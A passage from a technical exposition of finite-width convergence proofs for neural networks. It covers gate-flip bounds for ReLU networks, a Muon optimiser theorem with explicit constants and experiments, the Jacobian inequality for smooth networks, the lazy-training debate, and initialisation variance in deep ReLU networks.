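Induction on the number of steps takes the place of the first-exit argument. If the bound holds up to step $k$, then adding up the lengths of all the steps so far shows that no neuron has moved further than $4\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$. This is twice the distance for gradient flow and still less than $R$ in a wide enough network. It remains to show that the next step shrinks the residual by the right factor. Write $\Delta=u(k+1)-u(k)$ for the change in the outputs. Then

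$$\|y-u(k+1)\|^2=\|y-u(k)\|^2-2\,(y-u(k))\cdot\Delta+\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

If no gate flipped during the step, $\Delta$ would equal $\eta H(k)(y-u(k))$, and the middle term would reduce the squared residual by at least a fraction $\eta\lambda_0$ of itself. A finite step adds two errors.

Some gates may flip during a step, so Du and colleagues split the neurons into two groups, separately for each input. A neuron whose gate is not at risk keeps the same gate throughout training, so its contribution to the output changes exactly linearly. The at-risk neurons go into an error term, and the count $N$ controls its size. The good event needs no new condition for this, because the gate condition already bounds $N$.

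The other error is overshoot, the term $\|\Delta\|^2$. It is second order in the step size, so it does not appear in gradient flow. The bound on each neuron's gradient gives $\|\Delta\|^2\le\eta^2n^2\|y-u(k)\|^2$. With $\eta\le\lambda_0/(4n^2)$, overshoot cancels at most a quarter of the reduction. Choosing a small enough constant in $R$ keeps the error from flipped gates below another quarter, which leaves the factor $1-\eta\lambda_0/2$.

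In the 60-degree example, the largest step size this argument allows is $1/48$. With that step size, the squared residual shrinks by at least one part in 288 per step, so halving it takes at most about 200 steps.

Du and colleagues also treat gradient flow on both layers at once. The equation for the outputs then contains a second matrix, from the output weights, in addition to $H(t)$. This matrix also consists of inner products, so it has no negative eigenvalues and cannot slow the decay. However, the speed of an output weight depends on the size of $w_r\cdot x_i$, which has no upper limit when $w_r$ is Gaussian. The good event therefore also requires $|w_r(0)\cdot x_i|$ to be at most $3\sqrt{\ln(mn/\delta)}$ for all $mn$ combinations of neuron and input. A Gaussian variable exceeds this level so rarely that a union bound over all the combinations still gives a small failure probability,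 and the required width rises only by a logarithmic factor.

Du and colleagues checked the proof's main quantities on synthetic data. They drew 1,000 inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, gave them random Gaussian labels, and trained networks of several widths for 100 passes over the data. As the proof predicts, the wider networks converged faster, flipped a smaller share of their gates, and had a smaller maximum distance between any neuron and its starting point. The experiment does not test the width that the proof requires, because the factor $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$ for 1,000 inputs.

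## The same network trained with Muon: explicit constants and thirty measured runs

Roy and Chakraborty prove a training guarantee for the same two-layer ReLU network with every constant written out, so one can calculate the required width for a particular dataset and compare it with training runs on the same data.

Muon, an optimiser that has proved effective in training large language models, replaces gradient descent in this section. Muon keeps a running total of past gradients, called the momentum buffer. At each step, it multiplies the buffer by a factor $\mu$ between 0 and 1 and adds the current gradient. It then scales the buffer to length 1 and applies a polynomial five times to make its singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions) more equal. Finally, it subtracts $\eta$ times the result from the weights.

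The proof uses only two properties of this polynomial map. For every nonzero buffer $B$, the resulting update $O$ satisfies

$$\langle B,O\rangle\ \ge\ \kappa\,\|B\|_F,\qquad \|O\|\ \le\ M,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The first inequality means that the update points at least partly along the buffer, and the second limits its size. For Muon's polynomial, $\kappa=2/3$ and $M=5/4$ are valid constants.

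Only the vectors $w_r$ train, and the output weights stay at $\pm1$. (The theorem allows $\pm\alpha$ for any fixed $\alpha$, but the experiments use 1.) Suppose that the width satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ 5\cdot10^{12}\,\Big(\frac M\kappa\Big)^8\,\frac{n^4}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}\,\big(n+\|y\|^2\big).$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Muon reaches any target loss $\varepsilon>0$ within an explicit number of steps. The width depends on neither $\varepsilon$ nor $\mu$.

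### The event with its constants

The good event again has a residual, a kernel and a gate condition:

- $\|y-u(0)\|\le R_0$, where $R_0^2=3\,(\|y\|^2+n/2)/\delta$;
- $\|H(0)-H^\infty\|\le\lambda_0/4$;
- at most $m\,\kappa^2\lambda_0/(648M^2)$ of the $mn$ gates have $|w_r(0)\cdot x_i|\le\rho$, where $\rho=\delta\kappa^2\lambda_0/(1620M^2n)$.

Each condition fails with probability at most $\delta/3$, by the same uses of Markov's and Hoeffding's inequalities as before.

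The dataset in the experiments has 20 inputs in 100 dimensions, with $\lambda_0=0.335$ and $\delta=0.05$. The squared starting residual has mean 15, and the residual condition allows values up to 912. The distance $\rho$ is about $1.5\times10^{-7}$, and at most one gate in 136,000 may start within that distance of flipping.

Markov's inequality gives the bounds for the residual and gate conditions at any width. Only the kernel condition requires a wide network, and for this dataset the Hoeffding step requires about 307,000 neurons. At or above that width, random initial weights fall in the good event with probability at least 95%. The full theorem requires about $2\times10^{27}$ neurons, so nearly all of the width requirement comes from the deterministic half of the proof.

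### Steps that do not shrink with the gradient

In gradient descent the steps get shorter as the residual shrinks. Muon rescales its buffer, so each update has Frobenius norm at least $\kappa$, however small the gradient has become. Inside the region that the proof controls, the residual satisfies

$$\|y-u(t)\|^2\ \le\ \|y-u(t-1)\|^2-\frac{\kappa\eta\sqrt{\lambda_0}}4\,\|y-u(t-1)\|+nM^2\eta^2 .$$

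The middle term shrinks with the residual, while the last term, which comes from overshoot, stays the same. So with a fixed $\eta$, the inequality guarantees progress only until the residual's length is of order $\eta$. Reaching loss $\varepsilon$ requires a step size proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Each step then shortens the residual by at least a fixed amount, whereas gradient descent removes a fixed fraction.

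The number of steps in the guarantee therefore grows as $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for gradient descent. The theorem is also weaker, because it shows only that training reaches the target at some step, not that the loss goes to zero under a single step size. In a separate experiment with five targets from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$, Roy and Chakraborty found step counts consistent with the $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate.

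The bound on how far the weights move also needs a different argument, because the step lengths no longer form a shrinking geometric series. However, no step is longer than $\eta M\sqrt n$, and the theorem fixes the number of steps in advance. Multiplying the two shows that the whole weight matrix stays within a Frobenius distance

$$\frac{18\,M\sqrt n\,R_0}{\kappa\sqrt{\lambda_0}}$$

of its starting value. The step size is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the number of steps to $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ cancels, which is why the width does not depend on the target. This argument doesn't use the loss at all, so the proof avoids the circularity that Du and colleagues' proof has to resolve.

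However, this radius limits only the combined movement of all neurons, and a few of them could account for most of it. A neuron that moves further than $\rho$ accounts for more than $\rho^2$ of the squared radius, so at most $(\text{radius}/\rho)^2$ neurons can move that far. For this dataset the radius is about 7,880, which allows up to $2.9\times10^{21}$ of them. The proof assumes that each one may flip its gates on all 20 inputs, and it requires the flipped gates to be a tiny share of the total. That takes about $8\times10^{26}$ neurons, and rounding up in the final formula raises this to $2\times10^{27}$.

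### Which factors make the width so large

| Factor in the width formula | Value for this dataset |
|---|---|
| Numerical constant | $5\times10^{12}$ |
| $n^4$ | $160{,}000$ |
| $1/\delta^3$ | $8{,}000$ |
| $(M/\kappa)^8$ | $153$ |
| $1/\lambda_0^4$ | $79$ |
| $n+\lVert y\rVert^2$ | $25$ |
| Product | $2\times10^{27}$ |

The numerical constant accounts for almost 13 of the 27 orders of magnitude. Most of it comes from the 18 in the radius and the 1,620 in $\rho$, because both are squared in the count of far-moving neurons. The data contribute less than usual because twenty random inputs in 100 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so $\lambda_0$ is not far below its maximum of $1/2$.

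The factor of 153 comes from Muon's polynomial. The theorem also covers momentum gradient descent with each update rescaled to length 1. In that case $\kappa=M=1$, and the required width is about $1.3\times10^{25}$.

For bounded labels, the width required by the Muon theorem grows as $n^5$, while Du and colleagues' width grows as $n^6$. But with only 20 examples, the constants matter far more than the power of $n$. The explicit version of Du and colleagues' width from the previous section gives about $1.4\times10^{17}$ neurons for this dataset, and the Muon theorem requires 14 billion times as many.

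### What happened in the thirty runs

Roy and Chakraborty generated the labels with a fixed random ReLU network, the "teacher", and trained networks of six widths from 64 to 2,000, with five random starts at each width. The target loss was 0.01 and the momentum factor was 0.95. All 30 runs reached the target in fewer than 730,000 steps, compared with the theorem's upper bound of about 160 million.

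The proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel to stay above $0.5\lambda_0$. This eigenvalue was measured at every step, and its lowest value in any run was $0.826\lambda_0$. The lowest value per run averaged $0.871\lambda_0$ at width 64 and $0.990\lambda_0$ at width 2,000. The kernel also changed less in wider networks. Its largest change during training, relative to its starting norm, averaged 14.3% at width 64 and 3.1% at width 2,000.

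The weights never moved further than 0.17% of the permitted radius, but the radius is so large that this is not strong support for the proof. The longest movement, in a run at width 2,000, was about 13, or 3% of the typical length of the starting weight matrix. Spread evenly over the neurons, it comes to about 0.29 each, roughly two million times the distance $\rho$ within which the proof controls the gates. Staying inside the radius therefore does not explain why the kernel was so stable at these widths. The proof allows for every vulnerable gate to flip, and the runs were far from that worst case.

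The proof also requires the update to keep pointing partly along the current gradient, although the momentum buffer contains older gradients. The inner product of the gradient and the update, divided by the gradient's length, must be at least $1/3$. In separate runs at width 1,000 with five momentum factors, this value was about 2.7 for most of training and never fell below 0.695.

The 30 successful runs only loosely bound the probability of failure. They all share one dataset and one teacher, and even if they are pooled as independent draws, a method that failed 9.5% of the time would still get through 30 runs without a failure one time in 20. By the same standard, the five runs at any single width rule out only failure rates above 45%. Bounding the rate by the theorem's 5% would take 59 runs without a failure. The theorem doesn't cover networks this narrow, so the runs can't confirm or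 refute it, but they show that the width it requires is far from necessary on one easy problem.

### Gate flips and kernel drift across widths

In the experiment by Du and colleagues, wider networks trained faster, flipped a smaller share of their gates and kept every neuron closer to its starting point. They suggested that the speed came from a more stable kernel with a larger minimum eigenvalue, but they did not measure the kernel. The eigenvalues in the Muon runs fit this explanation, although those runs used a different optimiser.

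Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, measured both the gates and the kernel. They trained only the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, so the tangent kernel depends only on the gates. Their training set had 30 points on a sphere in five dimensions. The distances in the table are relative to the Frobenius norms of the limiting kernel and the starting kernel, respectively.

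| Width | Gates flipped per input | Share of gates flipped | Distance of starting kernel from its limit | Change in kernel during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 0.77% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 0.79% | 0.28% |

As the width $m$ increases, the number of flipped gates grows roughly as $\sqrt m$ and their share falls roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, the rates that the anti-concentration argument gives as upper bounds. The kernel's drift falls faster, roughly as $m^{-0.75}$. According to Chaudhari and Moura, this is because a flip on one input changes a kernel entry only if the neuron is on for the other input too, and because flips in opposite directions can cancel. At width 16,384, a bound that counted every flip in full would allow about 20 times the drift they measured.

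At every width in the table, the kernel starts farther from its limit than it later drifts. In the proofs, however, almost all of the required width is needed to control the drift, so tighter probability bounds for the starting kernel help little. For 16 inputs and a tanh network, Zhu estimates that using the variance of each neuron's contribution, instead of its worst-case size, cuts the width needed to bring the starting kernel within 0.3 of its mean from about 400,000 neurons to about 8,900. The full theorem still requires the same width, because the drift condition determines it.

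The gap is similar for smooth two-layer networks that learn to satisfy differential equations and related constraints. Lyu (2026), in *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs*, studied 770 training runs of these networks on eleven problems. In every run with more than 16 neurons, the smallest eigenvalue stayed above half of its reference value, the threshold the proofs need, at every checkpoint. The width that Lyu's theorem requires is more than twelve orders of magnitude larger than any in the runs.

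But width alone does not keep the kernel stable. In *From Sublinear to Linear*, Aich, Aich and Wade (2025) trained deeper networks of several widths on two classes of handwritten digits, using the same step size throughout. At width 1,024, the weights moved 1.87 from their start and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue fell substantially. Halving the step size reduced the movement to 0.158 and restored stability. Du and colleagues' theorem for finite steps likewise requires both sufficient width and a small enough step size.

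A predictable kernel at the start of training also doesn't guarantee a stable one later. In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. They estimated the spread of the starting kernel from 1,000 random draws of the weights, then treated the kernel as one long vector and measured how far it rotated during training. When the starting weights were small, the spread stayed low at every depth, but in networks with 256 channels per layer, the rotation grew tenfold with depth.

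## Smooth two-layer networks: one inequality on the Jacobian

The ReLU proofs above need most of their width to control the gates. Smooth activation functions such as softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, have a slope that changes gradually, with no gates to switch, so the Jacobian changes at most in proportion to the distance the weights have moved. This bound holds for every draw of the starting weights, so the good event needs no gate condition. The other conditions combine into one inequality.

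### The theorem and its proof

The inequality applies to any model with smooth outputs, whether or not it is a neural network. Let $J(W)$ be the Jacobian at weights $W$ and $r=y-u$ the residual, and write $J_0$ and $r_0$ for their starting values. Three numbers matter:

- $\sigma_0$, the smallest singular value of $J_0$. Its square is the smallest eigenvalue of the starting tangent kernel, because $H=JJ^\top$.
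- $L$, the *Lipschitz constant* of the Jacobian, which is the smallest number such that $\|J(W)-J(W')\|\le L\,\|W-W'\|_F$ for all $W$ and $W'$.
- $\|r_0\|$, the length of the starting residual.

If

$$\sigma_0^2\ >\ 4L\,\|r_0\|,$$

then gradient flow brings the training error to zero, and the whole path stays within a distance $2\|r_0\|/\sigma_0$ of the starting weights. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, use a version for finite steps, in which 16 replaces the 4 and the ball has radius $8\|r_0\|/\sigma_0$.

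The proof for gradient flow is short. Moving the weights by a distance $D$ changes the Jacobian by at most $LD$, so its smallest singular value falls by at most $LD$. The smallest singular value is therefore at least $\sigma_0/2$ within a distance $\sigma_0/(2L)$ of the initial weights.

Inside this ball, compare how fast the weights move with how fast the residual shrinks. The weights move at speed $\|J^\top r\|$, which is at least $(\sigma_0/2)\|r\|$. The residual equation then gives

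$$\frac{d}{dt}\|r\|=-\frac{\|J^\top r\|^2}{\|r\|}\ \le\ -\frac{\sigma_0}2\,\|J^\top r\| .$$

So the residual norm falls by at least $\sigma_0/2$ per unit of distance the weights travel. Since the norm cannot fall below zero, the path length is at most $2\|r_0\|/\sigma_0$. The inequality makes this bound smaller than $\sigma_0/(2L)$, so the weights never leave the ball, by the same first-exit argument as before. The squared residual norm decays at least as fast as $e^{-\sigma_0^2t/2}$.

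For the whole weight matrix, Du and colleagues' method gives a distance bound of $2\sqrt n\,\|r_0\|/\lambda_0$. When $\sigma_0^2$ is close to $\lambda_0$, the bound here is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n/\lambda_0}$.

### How the three numbers depend on the width

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi apply the theorem to the two-layer network of the earlier sections, with a smooth activation function whose first and second derivatives are bounded by $B$ in absolute value. They train only the first layer. Exactly half of the output weights are positive, and all of them equal $\pm1/\sqrt m$ when the labels have typical size 1. The matrix $X$, whose rows are the inputs, has operator norm $\|X\|$ between 1 and $\sqrt n$. This norm is around $\sqrt{n/d}$ when many inputs spread evenly over $d$ dimensions.

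The Lipschitz constant involves no chance at all:

$$L\ \le\ \frac{B\,\|X\|}{\sqrt m}.$$

For the smallest singular value, they use the *matrix Chernoff inequality*, which treats the kernel as a sum of $m$ independent matrices instead of bounding its $n^2$ entries one by one. It gives $\sigma_0^2\ge\lambda_0/2$, with failure probability at most

$$n\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m\lambda_0}{10B^2\|X\|^2}\Big).$$

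For the residual, they use the fact that the length of the output vector is itself a Lipschitz function of the Gaussian starting weights. Such functions concentrate sharply, and for any $s>0$,

$$\|r_0\|\ \le\ \sqrt n\,\big(1+(1+s)B\big)$$

with failure probability at most $\exp(-s^2n/(2\|X\|^2))$.

Of the three bounds, only the one on $L$ changes with the width. Putting them into the finite-step inequality gives

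$$m\ \ge\ 1024\,B^2\big(1+(1+s)B\big)^2\,\frac{n\,\|X\|^2}{\lambda_0^2}.$$

For evenly spread inputs with $\lambda_0$ of constant size, this width is of order $n^2/d$. The first layer has $md$ weights, so the theorem requires order $n^2$ weights. For ReLU networks, where the argument must again account for the gates, the same paper requires a width of order $n\|X\|^6/\lambda_0^4$, or $n^4/d^3$ for evenly spread inputs.

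With the sharper tail bound, lowering the failure probability also requires little extra width. For a softplus network and two inputs 60 degrees apart, where $\lambda_0\approx0.158$, cutting the failure probability of the residual condition from 0.5% to 0.05% raises the required width by about a quarter. The same tenfold cut multiplies the width by a thousand in Du and colleagues' theorem.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also bound $\lambda_0$ from below, which the argument about non-parallel inputs does not do. They show that

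$$\lambda_0\ \ge\ \mu^2\,\lambda_{\min}(Q),\qquad Q_{ij}=(x_i\cdot x_j)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $g\,\sigma'(g)$ for a standard Gaussian $g$, with $\sigma'$ the slope of the activation function. For softplus $\mu\approx0.207$. When the inputs are random points on the sphere and $n$ lies between $d$ and a small multiple of $d^2$, $\lambda_{\min}(Q)$ stays above a constant with high probability. The bound can be loose: in the two-input example it gives 0.032, a fifth of the true value.

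Their experiments suggest that far fewer weights are enough. They trained softplus and ReLU networks on 100 or 200 random inputs with random labels, varying the width and the input dimension, with ten runs per setting. They counted a run as successful if its relative error fell below 0.0025 within 15,000 steps. The boundary between failure and success closely followed the line $md=n$, where there is one first-layer weight per example, whereas the theorem requires order $n^2$ weights. Random inputs may be an easy case, though, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that the boundary could lie elsewhere for worse data.

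### Training both layers

*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) reduces the requirement by training the output weights too. Both layers start with Gaussian weights. Small initial output weights, rather than a factor $1/\sqrt m$ in the output formula, keep the outputs moderate.

The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight is the activation of the corresponding neuron. Let $\Phi$ be the $n$-by-$m$ matrix of starting activations. Since $\Phi$ forms part of the Jacobian, $\sigma_0$ is at least the smallest singular value of $\Phi$, which grows as $\sqrt m$. The Lipschitz constant stays of order $\|X\|$ as long as the output weights remain bounded. The ratio $\sigma_0^2/L$ therefore grows in proportion to $m$, compared with $\sqrt m$ when only the first layer trains.

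For evenly spread inputs with $n$ of order $d^2$ or a higher whole power of $d$, Song and colleagues need a width of order $n^{3/2}/d$, up to logarithms, which makes about $n^{3/2}$ weights in total. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, and ignoring constants, this is a million weights, compared with 100 million if the number were of order $n^2$. The result assumes that the output weights stay bounded throughout training, which is a condition on the training path rather than the starting weights. Without this assumption, the required number of weights rises to $n^{5/3}$.

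Their inequality is stricter than the one above because it contains an extra factor, the ratio of the Jacobian's largest singular value to its smallest, which is of order $\sqrt n$ in their setting. The factor comes from a proof that covers more general losses. For squared loss and gradient flow, the short argument above avoids it and also keeps the output weights bounded. The minimum width required by the inequality is then below $n$, so the binding requirement is that $\Phi$ have a positive smallest singular value, which requires at least $n$ neurons.

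One step in the proof by Song and colleagues needs repair. To bound how far $\Phi\Phi^\top$ deviates from its mean, they use a tail bound for the length of a Gaussian vector that ignores the vector's dimension. In 100 dimensions that length is typically about 10, but the bound implies that a length above 5 is extremely rare. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a lower bound for the same matrix differently, once the width is of order $n\log^2n$. Their result can replace the faulty step and changes the required width by at most logarithmic factors.

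The two papers also differ on how the chance of failure depends on the width. Song and colleagues say that their success probability approaches one exponentially fast in the width, and object that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's does not approach one even for infinite width. But one of the six terms in Song and colleagues' own failure bound, the term $e^{-Cs^2}$ for the starting residual, does not contain the width. Failure still becomes rare as the width grows, because $s$ can be chosen freely. The required width grows with $s$, so a wider network allows a larger $s$. Failure also becomes rare in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's proof, because the fixed failure term of $1/n$ in their theorem comes from a Chernoff bound that falls exponentially with the width.

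### Designing the start

A designer can make the inequality easier to satisfy without widening the network. The most direct way is to multiply the output by a constant $\alpha$. This multiplies $\sigma_0^2$ by $\alpha^2$ and $L$ by only $\alpha$. If the network's output starts at exactly zero, the residual starts at $y$ whatever the value of $\alpha$, and the inequality becomes

$$\alpha\ >\ \frac{4L\,\|y\|}{\sigma_0^2}.$$

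If the output starts at zero and $\sigma_0$ is positive, a large enough $\alpha$ always satisfies the condition. If the output starts at a nonzero value $u_0$, the starting residual also grows with $\alpha$, and scaling helps only if $\sigma_0^2>4L\|u_0\|$.

The required width $m$ can depend heavily on the output scale $\alpha$. In their survey *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) compare a two-layer network with its linear approximation at the start. At ordinary output scale, their bound on the difference vanishes only when $m$ is much larger than $n^5/d^4$, a condition they do not expect to be tight. With a zero starting output and $\alpha$ going to infinity, $md$ only has to be much larger than $n\log n$. For $n = 10{,}000$ examples in $d = 100$ dimensions, the first threshold is a trillion neurons and the second is about 920.

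Shrinking the labels has the same effect as scaling up the output. Song and colleagues assume that the vector of labels has length at most 1, so with 10,000 examples a typical label is no larger than 0.01. For labels of size 1, their inequality would give a width of order $n^{3/2}/\sqrt d$ instead of $n^{3/2}/d$.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses two simple ways to make the starting output zero. One is to pair neurons of opposite sign, as Park and colleagues do. The other, which works for any model, is to subtract the starting network's output from the trained network's output. Either way, the residual condition holds with certainty, and only the smallest singular value is left to chance.

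Small starting weights make the starting output small but not zero, and they can increase the required width, as in Arora and colleagues' ReLU theorem. In a smooth network that trains only its first layer, dividing the output weights by ten multiplies the required width by 100, because $\sigma_0^2$ falls by a factor of 100 and $L$ by only 10. Shrinking the first-layer weights instead brings each neuron's input so close to zero that the neuron is nearly linear, and the kernel approaches a multiple of $XX^\top$. That matrix has rank at most $d$, so $\lambda_0$ tends to zero when there are more examples than input dimensions. When both layers train, however, the output weights can start at exactly zero without increasing the required width, because the bound on $\sigma_0$ comes from $\Phi$, which does not contain them.

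The table applies these ideas to the two inputs at 60 degrees, with labels of size 1 and a total failure probability of 1%. The network uses softplus activations, and only its first layer is trained.

| Version of the argument | Width the inequality requires |
|---|---|
| Finite steps, random start, $B=1$ for both derivatives | 2.9 million |
| Using softplus's true bound of 1/4 on the second derivative | 180,000 |
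| Also pairing the neurons | 7,700 |
| Also replacing finite steps with gradient flow | 480 |

In the last row, the Chernoff bound on $\sigma_0$ replaces the inequality as the condition that determines the required width, which is about 1,010 paired neurons. Du and colleagues' theorem, with explicit constants, required 34 trillion neurons for a ReLU network on the same two inputs.

### The lazy-training criticism

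Chizat and colleagues argue that if nearly any smooth model satisfies the inequality once its output is scaled up by a large enough factor $\alpha$, then the convergence theorems explain little that is specific to neural networks. The model trains easily because it behaves like its linear approximation at initialisation, which they call *lazy training*. They prove that, for a zero starting output and a fixed training time, the distance the weights move and the gap between the model's outputs and those of its linear approximation both shrink as $1/\alpha$.

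The proof of the Jacobian inequality supports their reading. The weights move at most $2\|r_0\|/\sigma_0$, so the Jacobian changes by at most $2L\|r_0\|/\sigma_0$, which is at most a fraction $2L\|r_0\|/\sigma_0^2$ of its starting norm. If $\sigma_0^2$ is 100 times as large as the inequality requires, the Jacobian changes by no more than 0.5%. A network that satisfies the inequality by a wide margin can therefore learn almost no new features.

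In wide networks the scaling is usually implicit in the factor $\alpha(m)$ that multiplies the sum of $m$ neurons. Chizat and colleagues show that training becomes lazy whenever $m\,\alpha(m)$ grows without limit, which holds for the standard factor $1/\sqrt m$ but not for $1/m$. With $1/m$, both $\sigma_0^2$ and $L$ fall as $1/m$, so their ratio stays constant and extra width does not help satisfy the inequality.

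Their experiments test whether lazy training is useful in practice. In one, a network with 50 hidden neurons learned from 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, labelled by a teacher network with three neurons. Larger starting weights made training lazier, and the test error rose to a plateau at the level of the linear approximation. In another, the network with the factor $1/\sqrt m$ generalised poorly as the width increased, while the test error with $1/m$ stayed close to zero.

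They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. To make training lazy, they multiplied the output by $10^7$.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Earlier methods that do not learn their features had reached 82% to 84% on the same test. The lazy networks did much worse, but they also failed to fit their training data, despite having far more weights than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to poor conditioning, with some singular values of the Jacobian so small that training makes almost no progress in the corresponding directions. The results show that a guarantee of eventual convergence can have little practical value when $\sigma_0$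 is tiny. The test accuracies do not show how well a lazy network would predict if it had reached zero training error. Chizat and colleagues also cite a linearised network, with an architecture designed to avoid the conditioning problem, that reached 77.4%.

Song and colleagues hoped to avoid lazy training by making the initial output weights large relative to the first-layer weights. When they trained networks on handwritten digits, every ratio they tried gave zero training error, and larger ratios gave better test accuracy. They show that a known upper bound on the distance from the linear approximation tends to infinity as the ratio grows. They acknowledge that this allows non-lazy training but does not prove that it happens. Their convergence theorem also keeps the Jacobian within $\sigma_0/2$ of its initial value, a distance that is at most half the initial Jacobian's norm and usually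 much less. Any large change in the features would therefore have to happen in runs the theorem does not cover.

### The case for studying the lazy regime

In their survey, Bartlett and colleagues accept that the linear theory misses training in which the weights change substantially, but they give it a central place because it turns a hard non-convex problem into one that can be analysed with existing mathematics. Once the linear approximation is accurate, the theory identifies the solution that training finds, and they regard the resulting account of test error as the most complete available for such overparametrised models. Chizat and colleagues agree that the linear regime gave some of the first theoretical insights into how deep networks train, but they object to using it to explain why the networks succeed.

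The main alternative uses the factor $1/m$. In this *mean-field* regime, theorists follow the distribution of the neurons' weights instead of individual neurons. Bartlett and colleagues show that the weights still move substantially in the limit of infinite width, so the network can learn features. But the theorem they state holds over a fixed training time as the width goes to infinity, and it does not by itself show that training reaches zero error. Proofs of global convergence need further arguments to rule out training getting stuck with all the neurons at a few isolated points. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi describe this literature as focused on asymptotic results rather than on networks of finite size. The Jacobian inequality gives an explicit width and rate of convergence, but the features stay nearly fixed.

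Both sides can be right. The inequality explains why gradient descent can reach zero error on a non-convex problem, and the CIFAR-10 results are evidence that successful networks usually do so through a different mechanism.

### Arbitrary labels and generalisation

The labels enter the inequality only through the length of the starting residual. If the starting output is zero, any two sets of labels of the same length give the same guarantee. The theorem therefore still guarantees a perfect fit in the same ball, with the same bound on the rate, if we randomly shuffle the labels of a photograph collection. But a network trained on shuffled labels cannot usefully predict the labels of new photographs. Convergence alone therefore cannot explain good predictions, and any explanation has to use some property that separates real labels from random ones.

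In the lazy regime, the solution itself supplies such a property. Many sets of weights fit the training data, and gradient descent finds approximately the one closest to the start. With zero starting output, its distance from the start is about

$$\sqrt{y^\top H(0)^{-1}y},$$

which depends on how the labels line up with the eigenvectors of the kernel. In the softplus example with two inputs at 60 degrees, the limiting kernel has eigenvalues of about 0.43 and 0.16. Two equal labels of size 1 need a movement of about 2.2, and two opposite ones need about 3.6. The convergence guarantee is identical for both. For the same reason, a lazy network can fit the true labels in Arora and colleagues' image data with a smaller movement than random ones.

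## Deep ReLU networks: keeping signals and gradients in range

An input to a deep network passes through many layers of random weights before the output layer, compared with one in a two-layer network. Each layer slightly lengthens or shortens the vector it receives, and these changes multiply. The good event for a deep network therefore requires the signal to stay in range at every layer, along with the gradient that passes back through the same layers.

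Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved that gradient descent can train such networks to zero error if their width is polynomial in the sample size $n$ and the depth, which $L$ now denotes. With a single output, their network is

$$h_0=\sigma(Ax),\qquad h_\ell=\sigma(W_\ell h_{\ell-1})\ \text{ for }\ell=1,\dots,L,\qquad f(x)=b\cdot h_L .$$

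Each hidden vector $h_\ell$ has $m$ entries. The entries of $A$ and of every $W_\ell$ are independent Gaussians with variance $2/m$, and those of $b$ have variance 1. Training changes only the $W_\ell$. The inputs have length 1 and are at least $\varphi$ apart. They share a fixed last coordinate, which acts as a bias and keeps any two different inputs from being parallel.

### Why the weights have variance 2/m

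Fix the vector $h$ that enters a layer. Each neuron's input $g$ is then a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2\|h\|^2/m$. The ReLU removes the negative half, so

$$E\,\sigma(g)^2=\frac12\cdot\frac{2\|h\|^2}m=\frac{\|h\|^2}m .$$

Adding this up over the $m$ neurons gives $\|h\|^2$. The layer preserves the squared norm on average because the 2 in the variance makes up for the half that the ReLU removes. Practitioners call this choice *He initialisation*, after Kaiming He, who proposed it with colleagues in 2015.

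Small departures from the correct variance matter in a deep network. If the variance is $c$ times the correct value, the mean squared norm after $L$ layers is $c^L$. Hanin and Rolnick (2018) point out in *How to Start Training* that several standard initialisers used a variance of $1/m$ for layers of equal width. This gives $c=1/2$, so the mean squared norm is below $10^{-15}$ after 50 layers. The Keras library had a version of He initialisation that cut off the Gaussian at two standard deviations, which lowers the variance to 77% of the intended value and the mean squared norm after 50 layers to about $3\times 10^{-6}$. When Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits, the initialisers that preserved the norm were also the ones that let deep networks start learning quickly.

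### One layer adds a relative variance of 5/m

A correct mean does not guarantee that a particular draw of the weights preserves the norm. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so

$$E\,\sigma(g)^4=\frac12\cdot3\Big(\frac{2\|h\|^2}m\Big)^2=\frac{6\|h\|^4}{m^2}.$$

Subtracting the squared mean, $\|h\|^4/m^2$, leaves a variance of $5\|h\|^4/m^2$ per neuron. The neurons are independent given $h$, so the squared norm of the layer's output has variance $5\|h\|^4/m$, which is $5/m$ times its squared mean. The random sizes of the neurons' inputs contribute $4/m$ of this factor, and the random number of gates that are on contributes the other $1/m$.

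The ratio $\|h_\ell\|^2/\|h_{\ell-1}\|^2$ has the same distribution whatever $h_{\ell-1}$ is, so the ratios at different layers are independent and their second moments multiply. For a signal that starts with length 1, the squared norm after $L$ layers has mean 1 and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac5m\Big)^L-1}\ \approx\ \sqrt{\frac{5L}m}\quad\text{when } L \text{ is much smaller than } m.$$

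At depth 50 this gives:

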